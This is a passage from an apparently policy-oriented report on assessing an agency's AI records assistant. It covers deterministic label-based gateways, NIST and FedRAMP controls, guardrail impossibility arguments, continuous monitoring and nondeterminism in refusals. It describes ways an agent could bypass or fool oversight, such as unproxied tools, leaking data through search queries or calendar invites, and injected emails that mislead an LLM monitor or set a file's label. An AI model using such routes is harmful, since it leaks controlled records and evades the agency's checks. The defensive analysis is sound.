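5. The assistant saves a summary of the contract, and the gateway labels the new file controlled. Any later session that reads the summary will become controlled too.
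6. The assistant tries to email a supplier. The gateway finds a controlled session and an outside address, and blocks the message.

With the labels in the order public < internal < controlled < restricted, the rule for each item the assistant reads is

new session label = max(current session label, label of the item)

There are four possible session labels and four possible item labels, so an assessor can test this rule completely with 16 cases.

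The gateway would block the email in step 6 even if it contained only "Thanks, see you Tuesday", because it doesn't check whether the text reveals anything. The assistant therefore cannot get a record past the gateway by paraphrasing, translating or encoding it. A filter that searches outgoing mail for phrases from controlled records could miss records disguised in any of these ways.

NIST's catalog already provides for this kind of tracking. Under AC-16(1), an agency attaches labels to information "as information is created and combined", according to its own policies. Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026), in *Agenra*, give a fuller rule in a policy language they designed for AI agents. Each label has a sensitivity level *s*, a set of categories *C*, such as "credentials", and a mark *t* for whether the source is trusted. When an agent combines two pieces of information, the result has the label

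(max(s₁, s₂), C₁ ∪ C₂, t₁ ∧ t₂)

Data combined from two sources takes the higher sensitivity of the two and all the categories of both, and it is trusted only if both sources were. The agency could use the trust mark against prompt injection. The assistant's session would become untrusted once it read an email from outside, and the gateway could then refuse to send anything until an employee confirmed it. Adding the trust mark as a fourth fact would double the number of cases from 24 to 48.

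Session labels block a lot of harmless mail. After the assistant has read one controlled file, it can't write to anyone outside the agency for the rest of the session, whatever the subject. The employee can start a new session for each task, but this helps only if the tasks are separate. Shivakumar and colleagues avoid some of the blocking by labeling each value instead of the whole session. In their example, an agent reads a confidential report, and a small program copies the approved fields into a public summary. The agent may send the summary once, to one named person, but may not send the report.

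This works because an ordinary program selected the fields. Shivakumar and colleagues warn that changing a label does not remove secret content, so an agency needs a good reason for lowering one. Under AC-16(9), only a validated "regrading mechanism" may change a label, and NIST wants such mechanisms to have a single purpose and limited function. A language model asked to remove the sensitive parts of a contract would not qualify. AC-4(9) allows a person to review the text instead where a fully automated decision is not possible. The gateway could then check that someone had approved the message, but not that they had read it carefully.

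### Conditions for relying on the gateway

An assessor can base a finding on the gateway only if the agent cannot bypass it. *Epistemic Guard* (2026) describes an arrangement in which the software that hosts the agent starts every tool through a proxy, so the model has no other connection to those tools. The guarantee fails if the agent also has a tool outside the proxy, such as a command line or a built-in web fetcher. Li and colleagues found this kind of gap in deployed coding agents, where the restrictions were in individual tools and an agent could use one tool to do what another blocked.

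The records assistant could also send data out in less obvious ways. It could put part of a contract into a search query if it can search the web, or into an invitation to an outside guest if it can create calendar events. The assessor therefore needs a complete list of the assistant's tools and network connections, and has to check that each one goes through the gateway. An agency can keep this check manageable by giving the assistant few tools.

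The assistant must also be unable to change the gateway, its rules or its logs. The agency can run the gateway under a separate account that the assistant can't use. Shivakumar and colleagues wrote the core of their monitor in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs about a program, and proved properties of the code that actually runs. But they still have to trust the Python code that passes commands to the core, and their method of separating the agent from the monitor would not contain an agent that could run arbitrary Python code.

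The agency's records system, not the model, has to supply the labels. If the assistant could label its own summary, an attacker could send an email instructing it to choose "public". AC-3(3), mandatory access control, already forbids a program that has access to information from choosing the labels for anything it creates or changing the labels on anything else. The labels also have to be correct, because the gateway will release a controlled contract if a clerk has filed it as public. Text that an employee pastes into a request has no label, so the agency might treat it as controlled unless the employee says otherwise.

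The last condition is that the rules express what the agency wants. In the first version of their example, Shivakumar and colleagues required only that the text sent to the named person be public, so the agent could send unrelated public text instead of the summary. They fixed this by adding a rule about where the text came from. An assessor who compares the gateway only with its own table will not find a missing rule like this one, so the assessor also has to compare the table with the agency's policy.

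Rules become harder to check when they depend on earlier actions. Shivakumar and colleagues describe an agent that may delete file A once and file B once. The monitor holds a list of two single-use permissions, one for B followed by one for A, and uses up the first that fits each request. Someone then widens the permission for B to cover either file. If the agent now deletes A, it uses up the widened permission, so it can no longer delete B, which should be allowed, but can delete A again, which should not. An assessor who tested each command separately would miss this error because it appears only in a sequence. The 24 cases are enough for the records assistant because the session label is the only history that affects the gateway's decision.

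### When the gate is itself a language model

Many agencies will want a gate that can judge meaning, such as a second language model that reads each outgoing email and decides whether it reveals a controlled record. An agency could place this gate outside the assistant and route every email through it. But the gate's decision would depend on the email's wording, so the 24 cases would no longer cover all its possible inputs. The assessor would again have to estimate a failure rate from a large sample.

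An attacker may also be able to influence such a gate. Li and colleagues found that a model acting as a permission monitor received text that the agent controlled. An email that misleads the assistant could therefore cause it to write a message that also misleads the gate.

Making the gate deterministic doesn't solve this if it still has to interpret free text. A program that blocks any email containing the words "contract value" gives the same result every time, but it won't block an email that states the same fact in other words. David C makes this point about filters that look for known attack phrases, because an attacker can rephrase an attack in endless ways. The gateway is easy to test completely because its rules are fixed and each of its inputs has only a few possible values.

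A classifier can also assign the labels. Suppose the agency has too many old files to label by hand and uses a machine-learning program, which marks 2 percent of controlled records as internal. The gateway would pass all 24 tests, yet a records officer's assistant could send those records outside. The assessor would need to estimate the labeling errors separately, using a random sample of controlled records.

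An agency can combine the two kinds of gate if it keeps them separate. In *VReAct*, Afoud and Wu (2026) pair fixed checks with an optional language-model judge so that they can measure what each contributes. In their pilot study, the fixed checks made eight of the nine corrections. The study was small and mostly concerned whether an agent stops when it can't make progress, so it provides little evidence about security, but the same separation would help an assessor. If the judge can block an email that the gateway would allow, but cannot release one that the gateway has blocked, the judge's mistakes cannot cause a controlled record to leave. The assessor could then base the AC-4 finding on the fixed rules and report the judge's failure rate separately.

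### Official and academic support

*ConfGuard* (2026) calls a deterministic policy outside the model the "dominant defense pattern" for AI agents, and research systems such as CaMeL, FIDES and Progent follow it. *ConfGuard* applies the pattern to factory maintenance. Its monitor rejects a tool call if its values are physically inconsistent with a calibrated model of the machine. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) compares two agents that follow the same plan under a monitor. One of them may also carry out instructions hidden in any untrusted content it has read during the session.

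Mandl, Mandl and Häusl (2026), in *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes*, make the case most directly in terms of randomness. They argue for starting with which differences between runs affect later steps, rather than whether the outputs are identical. In what they call a Deterministic Envelope, the model may take a different route each time, but its result must satisfy a rule fixed in advance to be accepted. For the records assistant, two drafts of an email are equivalent if they have the same role, label and destination. Mandl and colleagues add that the check must come before any irreversible effect, such as sending an email.

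They also report measurements by Dhage, who ran agents repeatedly on regulated tasks. Restricting the order of steps, forcing the choice of tool and checking the output had mixed effects on reproducibility. When Dhage also checked the format of the agent's plan before any tool ran, most configurations became fully reproducible. A reproducible plan can still break a rule every time, so this is better evidence that fixed checkpoints reduce variation than that they prevent leaks.

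Security engineers call a highly privileged program a "confused deputy" when an attacker tricks it into acting on the attacker's behalf. They can usually repair such a program, but David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, considers language models "inherently confusable" because they do not separate instructions from data. He therefore wants designers to concentrate on "deterministic (non-LLM) safeguards that constrain the actions of the system" and to rely less on keeping malicious text away from the model.

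David C does not present these safeguards as a complete solution. An attacker who controls the records assistant could still do anything the gateway allows, such as sending a controlled record to the wrong colleague, and some requirements concern matters that fixed rules cannot decide. He also recommends techniques that make injection harder, and logging that could reveal an attack while the attacker is still refining it, since blocked tool calls may be an early sign. If a system's security cannot tolerate the remaining risk, he suggests the system may not be a good use for a language model.

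## The view that assessment must be continuous

Even with a gateway, an agency relies on the model for anything that fixed rules cannot decide, such as whether a summary for a colleague reveals more than it should. Some security researchers think no one-time assessment, however well designed, can settle whether the model's guardrails hold for these decisions. A guardrail is a rule, filter or trained restriction meant to stop a model from accepting or producing prohibited content. Attackers keep finding new wordings that get past guardrails, and vendors keep replacing models, so a test result from March may not describe the system in September.

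The main theoretical argument for this view comes from Apostol Vassilev, a senior scientist at NIST. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) extends a theorem by the logician Kurt Gödel to AI. The article appeared in the May-June 2026 issue of IEEE Security & Privacy, and a NIST news release that June reported Vassilev's conclusion that no finite set of guardrails can be "universally robust against adversarial prompts".

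### Vassilev's proof

Vassilev starts from a policy that divides prompts into acceptable and unacceptable. He counts policies, technical controls and monitoring mechanisms as guardrails, and treats them as *checkers*. A checker receives a statement and a possible proof of it, and accepts only if the statement is true and it can verify the proof.

Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent, finite set of rules covering ordinary arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Vassilev uses a 1974 version by Gregory Chaitin, which concerns the length of computer programs. A short program can print a million zeros, but a million random digits usually need a program about as long as the digits themselves. Chaitin showed that a fixed set of rules can never prove, for any particular text, that its shortest program is longer than a certain limit. Vassilev applies this to prompts:

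1. There are infinitely many unacceptable prompts, because anyone can lengthen one with harmless text. In his example, the added text asks about the weather and then tells the system to ignore that request.
2. Choose a number *n*, and consider the statement "every program that prints prompt *x* is longer than *n* bits". Only finitely many programs have *n* bits or fewer, and each prints at most one prompt. The statement is therefore true of infinitely many unacceptable prompts.
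3. Suppose the checker can verify this statement for at least one of them. Someone could then write a program that goes through all unacceptable prompts and all possible proofs, shortest first, and prints the first prompt for which the checker accepts a proof.
4. That program is short. It contains *n* only once, and writing *n* takes about log₂ *n* bits, or 20 bits if *n* is a million. The rest of the program stays the same length whatever *n* is, so for a large enough *n* the whole program is shorter than *n* bits.
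5. The program has now printed a prompt that, according to the verified proof, no program that short can print. This is a contradiction, so the checker cannot verify the statement for any unacceptable prompt, although it is true of infinitely many.

Vassilev's conclusion that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy doesn't follow from the steps above. The statement that the checker cannot verify is about the shortest program that prints a prompt, and a guardrail can block the prompt without verifying that statement. Step 3 even assumes that a program can pick out the unacceptable prompts, which is the task guardrails supposedly fail at. Two simple counterexamples are a guardrail that blocks everything, which would be useless but which no prompt evades, and an ordinary text search, which can enforce a list of banned phrases without error.

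Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, prove a more careful result about a model's outputs. If the model can produce any finite text, a program can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one exactly when some algorithm can decide whether a given text breaks the policy. Such an algorithm exists for a list of banned phrases, but not for a general ban on computer code that does something harmful when run, because no algorithm can predict what every program will do. Under a policy like that, a guardrail that blocks every forbidden output must also block infinitely many permitted ones.

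Real systems limit how long a text can be. A policy about texts of limited length is always decidable, because a table could in principle list the verdict on each one. Amer and colleagues include bounded outputs among the cases where exact enforcement is possible. Vassilev offers a second theorem for prompts of limited length, but it has the same gap as the first. He makes a stronger practical point, which is that a modern model's input can hold too many different prompts for any organization to test them all. The agency therefore cannot test the records assistant completely, for a practical reason that does not depend on Gödel's theorem.

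### Frequency, cost and harm

Neither result shows how often guardrails fail. Amer and colleagues state that their theorem gives no positive lower bound on the average error. For example, a guardrail that failed only on prompts longer than a million words would fail on infinitely many prompts, but its failure rate in ordinary office use would be zero.

The proof also doesn't establish how much effort an attack takes. Vassilev points out that it provides no method for constructing a prompt, so an attacker might need hours or decades. It doesn't distinguish between a prompt that makes the assistant write a rude poem and one that makes it mail out a contract file. Evidence about effort and harm has to come from experiments and incidents.

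The proof is also limited to checkers that judge prompts. Vassilev's list of guardrails is broader and includes role-based access control, approval workflows, policy engines and safety interlocks, all of which can work outside the model. In NIST's release, he says that some prompt can potentially defeat "any defensive infrastructure that you have built around your AI system". But the proof does not cover the gateway described earlier, which decides without reading any prompt. Amer and colleagues prove that a monitor can exactly enforce a ban on a named set of actions if it sees every action and can stop each one before it happens.

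Vassilev's proof is weak support for continuous assessment. If his conclusion were correct, it would apply equally to the guardrails after every update, so it wouldn't show that updating them helps. The practical reasons, that attackers learn and systems change, are better.

### Red teams, updates and recovery

Vassilev proposes a three-part program, which NIST summarizes in its release. Red teams, testers acting as attackers, search constantly for prompts that get past the guardrails. The organization updates the guardrails against each prompt the red teams find. Because some attacks will succeed anyway, the organization also prepares to limit the damage and recover quickly.

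A red team testing the records assistant might find that a hostile email works if it is disguised as a delivery receipt. The agency could then change the operator's instructions or add a filter, and keep the email in a collection of attacks to rerun after every change. It could limit damage by capping how many files the assistant may open in an hour. To recover, it would need logs that show which records were disclosed and a procedure for telling the people affected.

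Vassilev aims for a point where "the cost of finding new exploits exceeds attackers' resources", without expecting the system to become impregnable. This is reasonable but hard to assess, because the agency would have to know what resources its attackers have. A filter that stops a casual attacker may not stop a foreign intelligence service. An attack can also become easier after the assessment, for example when someone publishes a wording that works on a widely used model.

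Some companies want to automate the repeated testing. Help Net Security's article on the proof, *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt*, cites Nancy Wang, chief technology officer of the password company 1Password, who says a change to a model, a prompt or an agent's configuration should automatically trigger a set of prepared attacks. These attacks would quickly show whether an old weakness had come back, but they would not find new ones, so Vassilev also wants people searching for those.

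### Continuous monitoring in the existing rules

Federal agencies already have to monitor their systems continuously under control CA-7, which is in the low, moderate and high baselines. An agency chooses metrics, decides how often to monitor them and how often to assess its controls, analyzes and responds to the results, and reports the system's status to named officials.

CA-7 lets the agency choose the metrics and the frequencies, so the agency could name the assistant's failure rate as a metric, measure it weekly and have the result sent to the authorizing official without any change to the catalog. But an agency can also satisfy CA-7 with metrics that don't measure the model's behavior, such as the number of missing patches. NIST's automated checks of stored settings have the same limitation, since the settings can stay correct while the model's behavior gets worse. Even if the agency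 does track the failure rate, a finding of "satisfied" on CA-7 means that the agency monitors the rate and responds to it, not that the rate is low.

Under ongoing authorization, the official reviews the monitoring results at agreed intervals and decides each time whether the risk is still acceptable, instead of waiting for an authority to operate to expire. Certain events can also trigger a review, such as a significant change, which NIST defines as one "likely to substantively affect the security or privacy posture of a system" (quoted in FedRAMP's *Significant Changes*).

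In September 2025, the Defense Department announced its own move toward continuous assessment, the Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct. The department criticized its earlier process for relying on static checklists and manual work. The construct has five phases (design, build, test, onboard and operations), and automated monitoring begins when a system enters service. As announced, it consists of phases and principles and does not specify how to measure a language model's behavior.

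### FedRAMP 20x

FedRAMP is the government program that checks commercial cloud services so that agencies can reuse the results. Most agencies that want a leading model will rent it as a cloud service. The program's new process, FedRAMP 20x, relies more on repeated automated checks and less on written descriptions. According to Fed Gov Today's *FedRAMP 20x Is Recasting Compliance as Continuous Trust*, FedRAMP's leaders want to move the government away from "point-in-time assessments".

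FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026) announced that the process had left its pilot stage in June 2026, and applications opened in August. FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026* sets June 11, 2027, as the last day for new certifications under the older process, known as Rev5. AI companies were among the first to use the new process. *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification* (Will, 2026) reported in November that Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, had earned the first full certification in Class C, the class closest to the old moderate level. OpenAI's ChatGPT held a pilot certification in the same class, and Google's Gemini for Government held one in the class below. Nearly 100 products had begun the process, including some from Anthropic.

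Providers must meet a list of Key Security Indicators, which are short statements of security outcomes. FedRAMP's *Persistent Validation and Assessment*, a rule from the pilot, required providers to check the indicators for machines at least once every seven days and the others every three months. FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026) links several of them to CA-7 or its enhancement on risk monitoring. These indicators cover configuration testing, change logging, supply chain risks and general security improvements. A provider could meet all of them without measuring how often its model follows a hostile instruction.

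Such a measurement would fit FedRAMP's rules, though. FedRAMP's *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026) distinguishes evidence that a safeguard is in place from evidence that it works. In FedRAMP's example, a provider first confirms that its firewall rules exist, then confirms that the firewall blocks traffic, perhaps with counts of blocked and unblocked traffic. An assessor could ask for equivalent counts for a model's guardrails.

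The provider's results would still cover only the provider's part. A FedRAMP certification is not an agency's authority to operate, and FedRAMP reminds agencies to do their own continuous monitoring. The provider's reports may also lag behind the model. Providers must submit ongoing certification reports every quarter, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026), but a vendor can replace a model more often than that.

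### When the vendor changes the model

Suppose the records assistant completes 299 clean runs, and the vendor then releases a new version of the model. The new version has different weights, so it computes different scores for every request. It may be better on average and still fail on requests that the old one refused. The 299 runs remain good evidence about the old version, but how far they apply to the new one is a matter of judgment. An agency that wants the same confidence in the new version has to test again.

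To do that in time, the agency has to know about the change. FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026) sorts changes by their likely effect on customers:

| Type of change | FedRAMP's examples | Notice to agencies |
|---|---|---|
| Routine recurring | Ordinary patches, fixes and small improvements | None |
| Adaptive | Adding models to an approved AI service without exposing agency data to new services | Within 10 business days after the change |
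| Transformative | Adding an AI capability that affects agency data in a new way, such as training on it | 30 and again 10 business days before; within 5 business days after the change, and again after checking it |

The examples do not include an update to a model already in use. A provider might call such an update adaptive, or might treat a small one as routine and send no notice. Even if the provider sends a notice, two working weeks could pass before it arrives. In that time, at 100 relevant requests a day, the assistant could handle 1,000 of them on a model the agency had never tested.

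The government chose this arrangement deliberately. The pilot version of FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notifications* quotes a White House budget office memo asking for a process that "does not require advance Government approval", so that agencies get improvements sooner. It expects authorizing officials to account for the risk of providers' changes when they authorize a service. This is reasonable for most software, because a provider can say what it changed and which functions the change might affect. But a model's vendor cannot reliably list which behaviors changed, only what it meant to improve.

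An agency can avoid unexpected model changes by pinning the version, which means asking the provider for a fixed, named version instead of the newest one. Earlier test results then still apply to the model in use, and the agency can test the next version on the same requests before switching. This seems a minimum precaution for a system whose safety depends on a model's refusals.

Pinning only delays the retest, however, because the provider eventually retires old versions. The version name covers just the model, so a new filter on the provider's side, an edit to the operator's instructions or an extra tool can still change what the assistant does. An agency that rents the model can't compare hashes of the weights, so it has to trust the provider that nothing has changed. Pinning also lets attackers practice on a model that doesn't change.

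Because of that last problem, pinning conflicts with Vassilev's program. He wants frequent updates to the guardrails, while pinning keeps out any improvement the vendor has trained into a newer model. An agency can partly reconcile the two by pinning the model and updating its own filters and instructions, but those updates also change the system's behavior, so each one requires another test.

### Before the first day and after the first leak

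An authorizing official has to decide whether to authorize a system before any monitoring data exist, so continuous assessment can add to a good initial test but cannot replace it. Under existing rules, a system can enter ongoing authorization only after a full initial authorization, and FedRAMP requires an independent assessment at the start and every year afterward for all but its entry-level certifications. To make less depend on the initial test, the official can first authorize the assistant for a small group of employees, without access to controlled records, and widen its use as results come in.

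A more serious objection is that monitoring finds some failures only after the harm is done. If the assistant attempted one leak a day, as in the earlier example, and staff reviewed the logs weekly, about seven controlled records could leave before anyone looked. The agency can use a backup to restore files that an attacker has altered or deleted, but it can't undo the disclosure of a contract to an outsider. Monitoring the model is therefore a poor substitute for blocking the message when a rule forbids disclosure.

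Monitoring works much better behind a gateway. The gateway stops each forbidden email and logs the attempt, so the agency can count the model's failures without being harmed by them. These counts also come from employees' real requests, which are hard to imitate in a test. But the counts accumulate slowly. The agency that wanted about 109,000 clean runs, to show a rate of one attempted leak a year, would need almost three years of use at 100 requests a day, and the vendor would probably have replaced the model by then.

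A failure rate measured through monitoring is also an estimate, so it needs confidence bounds just as a rate from a test does. Suppose the agency checks 500 requests a week, expects a failure rate of 1 percent, and investigates whenever it sees ten or more failures. Chance alone would trigger an investigation in about 3 percent of weeks, or once or twice a year. If the true rate doubled to 2 percent, the agency would still miss the change in the first week nearly half the time. A lower threshold would catch the change sooner but cause more false alarms.

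Retesting has a similar weakness. If a vendor released 12 versions in a year, each with a true failure rate of 1 percent, and the agency ran the 299-run test on all of them, the chance that at least one would pass is about 46 percent. If the true failure rate were 0.1 percent instead, the agency would wrongly reject about three of the 12. Amer and colleagues recommend writing down the tolerated error rate, the expected use, the expected adversary, and who reviews the mistakes. The agency can then compare each new estimate with a fixed standard, though the estimates remain uncertain.

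The adversary is the hardest of these to monitor. A month without a successful injection may mean that the guardrails stopped every attack, or that nobody tried one. The agency can check by having its own red team plant hostile emails in the assistant's mail, but the result will then depend on the team's skill.

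## Does removing randomness make a test result general?

If randomness is what makes the records assistant hard to assess, an agency could try to remove it. One run would then tell an assessor as much as one check of an account lockout, and the existing procedures would need no new statistics. Whether this works depends on why the assistant's behavior varies. There are three causes:

- Token sampling: the software picks each token partly by chance.
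- Numerical differences: the model's scores can differ slightly between two runs of the same input, even at a temperature of zero.
- Wording: a different input leads to different scores.

Setting the temperature to zero removes random sampling, and special software can remove numerical differences between runs. Neither step shows how the model will respond to a wording that nobody has tested.

### Why the same input can give different scores

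Computers round numbers to a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum can depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. Real hardware keeps more digits, but a large model performs billions of additions for each token.

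The order of additions depends on how busy the server is, according to *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which the AI company Thinking Machines Lab published in September 2025. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch. When there are few requests, it may split one long sum among several processor cores and then add up the parts, and when there are many, one core may do the whole sum. The lab found that the same batch gives the same result every time, because the programs that run a language model generally avoid combining a graphics chip's parallel calculations in whatever order they finish, which had been a common explanation for the changing order. An assessor who tests the assistant on a quiet evening could therefore get a different answer at noon, when other employees are using it.

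Rounding differences rarely change which token the model picks, because the top token usually scores well above the others. They can change it when two tokens have almost equal scores. Thinking Machines Lab gave Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at a temperature of zero and got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

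Thinking Machines Lab then rewrote the calculations so that the order of additions no longer depended on the batch, and all 1,000 answers were identical. The fix made the software slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, the standard software answered 1,000 requests in 26 seconds, while the first reproducible version took 55 seconds and an improved one took 42.

One changed token can alter everything after it. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests through Llama 3.1 8B one at a time, then again on a busy server. The two answers to a request typically matched for hundreds of tokens, but diverged quickly after the first difference. That first different token could determine whether the records assistant refuses or issues a command to send mail.

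### Reproducible software in 2026

Agencies that run their own models can now get reproducible output from standard software. vLLM, a popular open-source program for running models, has a mode that makes output independent of the batch, described in its documentation page *Batch Invariance*. The mode works on certain NVIDIA, AMD and Intel chips and is still in beta. SGLang, a similar program, has its own deterministic mode.

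Both modes also work at temperatures above zero. The software generates its random numbers from a starting value called a seed, and the same seed gives the same numbers. An assessor can therefore run a request with 20 different seeds to see how the assistant's responses vary, and later repeat any of those runs exactly.

These modes do not yet work equally well for every model. *Vosti* (Qin, Du et al., 2026) compared models' raw scores bit by bit while changing the batch and other details of how the server ran the model. It tested each program's reproducible mode in two configurations. With Llama 3.1 8B, three of the four configurations matched in all 784 comparisons. With Gemma 3 4B, all four had mismatches. In each configuration, between 40 and 103 of the 296 comparisons that changed only the batch did not match. A mismatch in the scores does not always change the chosen token, but an agency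 would have to check its own model instead of relying on the name of the mode.

Qin and colleagues also built their own software and proved, under stated assumptions, that its scores do not depend on the batch. The software passed all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. The guarantee covers one model in one fixed configuration on a single graphics chip, and does not extend to different hardware or a new compiler version. They add that a deterministic system can still be consistently wrong.

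Agencies may also switch off a reproducible mode because it slows the system down. Gond and colleagues measured SGLang with 11 simultaneous requests, of which only one needed reproducible output. Switching on the deterministic mode cut total throughput from 931 tokens per second to 415, because all 11 requests had to use the slower calculations. Their alternative generates text at full speed. It then rechecks the text in fixed-size blocks and redoes any part that fails, but only for requests that need reproducible output. If an agency switches the mode on for the assessment and off for daily use, the assessor has tested a slightly different system from the one employees use.

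Agencies that rent a model have less control. Microsoft warns customers of its hosted OpenAI models that outputs may differ even when the seed and the server configuration identifier are the same. OpenAI promised only a "best effort" for its seed setting. A user's post on the company's forum, *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, reports that OpenAI has marked the setting for retirement in one interface and left it out of a newer one.

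Some hosted models no longer let customers set the temperature. OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models, notes that Anthropic removed the setting from Claude Opus 4.7 and that the model ignores any value a customer sends. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* lists the same change for Claude 5 Sonnet. An assessor could request a temperature of zero from such a model and wrongly state in the assessment report that sampling was off.

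### How often a refusal changes between runs

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how much sampling and numerical differences affect refusals. He gave 876 harmful requests to four models, using five seeds at each of four temperatures, for 70,080 responses. Another model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, labeled each response as a refusal, partial help or full help. The table shows the share of requests whose five runs at one temperature did not all get the same label.

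| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 9.2% | 12.0% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 15.4% | 17.6% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 20.1% | 18.6% |
| 1.0 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 22.8% | 18.4% |

Lowering the temperature makes results more consistent across runs. For Llama 3.1 8B, one run at a temperature of 1 matched the majority of five runs for 90.3 percent of requests, and one run at zero did so for 98.7 percent. This suggests that an assessor who turns sampling off can rely on a single run, but only to predict other runs of the same request.

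The variation that remains at a temperature of zero comes partly from the computation and partly from the grader. Qwen 2.5 produced five identical responses for only 154 of the 876 requests. For nine of those 154, the grader gave the identical responses different labels. Grading errors therefore account for at least nine of the 81 requests on which Qwen 2.5 seemed to change its decision at this temperature.

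Qwen 2.5's text varied for about 82 percent of requests at that temperature, but its label varied for only 9 percent, so most of the numerical differences did not affect whether it refused. Mandl and colleagues cite two similar findings about agents, by Bjarnason and colleagues and by Yagubyan, in which repeated runs diverged early but did not necessarily end in different results. For AC-4, an assessor can ignore differences in how refusals are phrased and check whether the assistant tried to send the record.

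Refusals were least stable where the rule was unclear. Larsen found that for 89 percent of 112 requests involving copyrighted text, fewer than 16 of the 20 runs got the same label. None of the 15 requests about self-harm was that unstable. An agency testing its own rule might similarly find that a model reliably refuses to forward a whole contract but is much less consistent about a two-line summary of one.

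The percentages probably won't carry over to an agency's system. All four models are small by 2026 standards, and Larsen gave them no operator's instructions. He also counted partial help as a separate label, which increases the number of changes. When he merged partial help with refusals, the average share of requests with any change across the 20 runs fell from 24.9 percent to 11.4 percent.

### How much the wording matters

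Several experiments from 2026 changed the form of a request but kept its content the same. *Question, Then Affirm* (2026) tested Qwen3.5-VL-27B on 108 sets of matched prompts, each presenting the same content as a statement, a question, and a question followed by an affirmation. The model refused 29.6 percent of the statements but only 8.3 percent of the questions. Some of that drop may be reasonable, because asking a question is different from asserting something. But adding the affirmation, which commits the user to the content again, raised refusals only to 19.4 percent. In 13 sets, the model refused only the statement.

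Chance differences between runs are unlikely to explain the gap between statements and questions. They would turn some refusals into answers and some answers into refusals, but here refusals fell from 32 to nine.

Grammar also affects how often harmless requests are refused. In *Mood Matters* (2026), commands and plain statements led to the most refusals of harmful requests, at 100 and 98 percent respectively. They also led to the most refusals of harmless requests, at 25 and 30 percent. An assessor who writes every test as a blunt command may therefore be using the form the assistant is most likely to refuse, and would overestimate how well it keeps the rule when employees ask in other ways.

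*Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) describes an experiment that reworded cyber defense requests a model had refused, without changing their purpose. In one example, Llama 3.3 70B refused the original request but began to help with a lightly edited version. A single pair like this is weak evidence that the wording mattered, because a model that samples its tokens might also have answered the original on a second try. To measure the effect of wording, an assessor has to run both versions repeatedly, or use reproducible software so that nothing else changes.

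Other researchers think much of the reported sensitivity to wording comes from poor scoring. A scoring program that accepts only one format can mark a correct answer wrong because the model phrased it differently. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on six benchmarks, using 12 templates that asked for the answer in different ways. On one set of science questions, Gemma 2 scored from 25 to 90 percent under rigid scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points across the templates. When a language model judged the meaning of the answers instead, the standard deviation fell to half a percentage point.

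The correction has limits, partly because language models used as judges can also be sensitive to wording. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) examines how rephrasing a judge's instructions affects its verdicts. Scoring that allows for phrasing also does not always raise a model's score. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) tested a method that scores several paraphrases of each answer choice. The method made right and wrong choices look more likely by nearly equal amounts, and accuracy fell 1.9 points on one benchmark and rose 4.0 on another.

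Hua and colleagues make a good case that average scores are steadier than earlier studies suggested. But an average can stay the same while individual results change. When people checked the models' answers to 300 of the questions under all 12 templates, the answers to 73 percent of the questions were either all correct or all wrong. For the other 27 percent, at least one template changed the result, even though the temperature was zero. Numerical differences may explain some of these changes. The share of consistent questions ranged from 52 percent on a set of difficult science questions to 88 percent on a set of short factual ones.

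The average is enough for choosing between two models, because gains on some questions offset losses on others. But under AC-4, refusing one request doesn't make up for sending a contract outside the agency in response to another. Scoring is also less likely to be a problem for the records assistant, because the log usually shows whether it tried to send a file.

The order of the input can matter just as the wording can, because the software turns everything the model reads into one sequence of tokens. Ten emails can appear in 3,628,800 different orders, and each order is a separate input with its own scores. The agency can reduce this variation by always sorting mail by date, but it can't control which ten emails arrive.

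### Two phrasings of one request

The earlier example of grouping by meaning used two requests that the agency's rule forbids. One employee writes, "Send this contract to my personal address." Another writes, "I'm locked out of my account, so please forward the contract to my home email before the 3 p.m. deadline." The model might give the tokens that begin each response the following scores, which are again invented.

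| Request | Score for refusing | Score for asking a question | Score for sending | Chance of sending at temperature 1 | Result at temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal address | 2 | 1 | 0 | 9% | Always refuses |
| Locked out | 1 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 43% | Always starts to send |

An assessor could run the request about the personal address 1,000 times at a temperature of zero, on fully reproducible software, and see 1,000 refusals. A second assessor would get the same result, and so would an employee who typed the same sentence next month, if the system and the mail and files in its input had not changed. The finding would be repeatable and accurate for that input, but it would not show that the assistant sends the contract whenever someone claims to be locked out.

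The 1,000 runs would also provide no more information than one, because the within-prompt correlation is exactly 1. With sampling on, ten runs of the same request would probably have included at least one attempt to send the file, which would have shown the assessor that the refusal was not reliable. Turning sampling off removes the risk of such an attempt for this request, but raises it from 43 percent to 100 percent for the other request. Whether a temperature of zero makes the assistant safer overall depends on which kind of request is more common.

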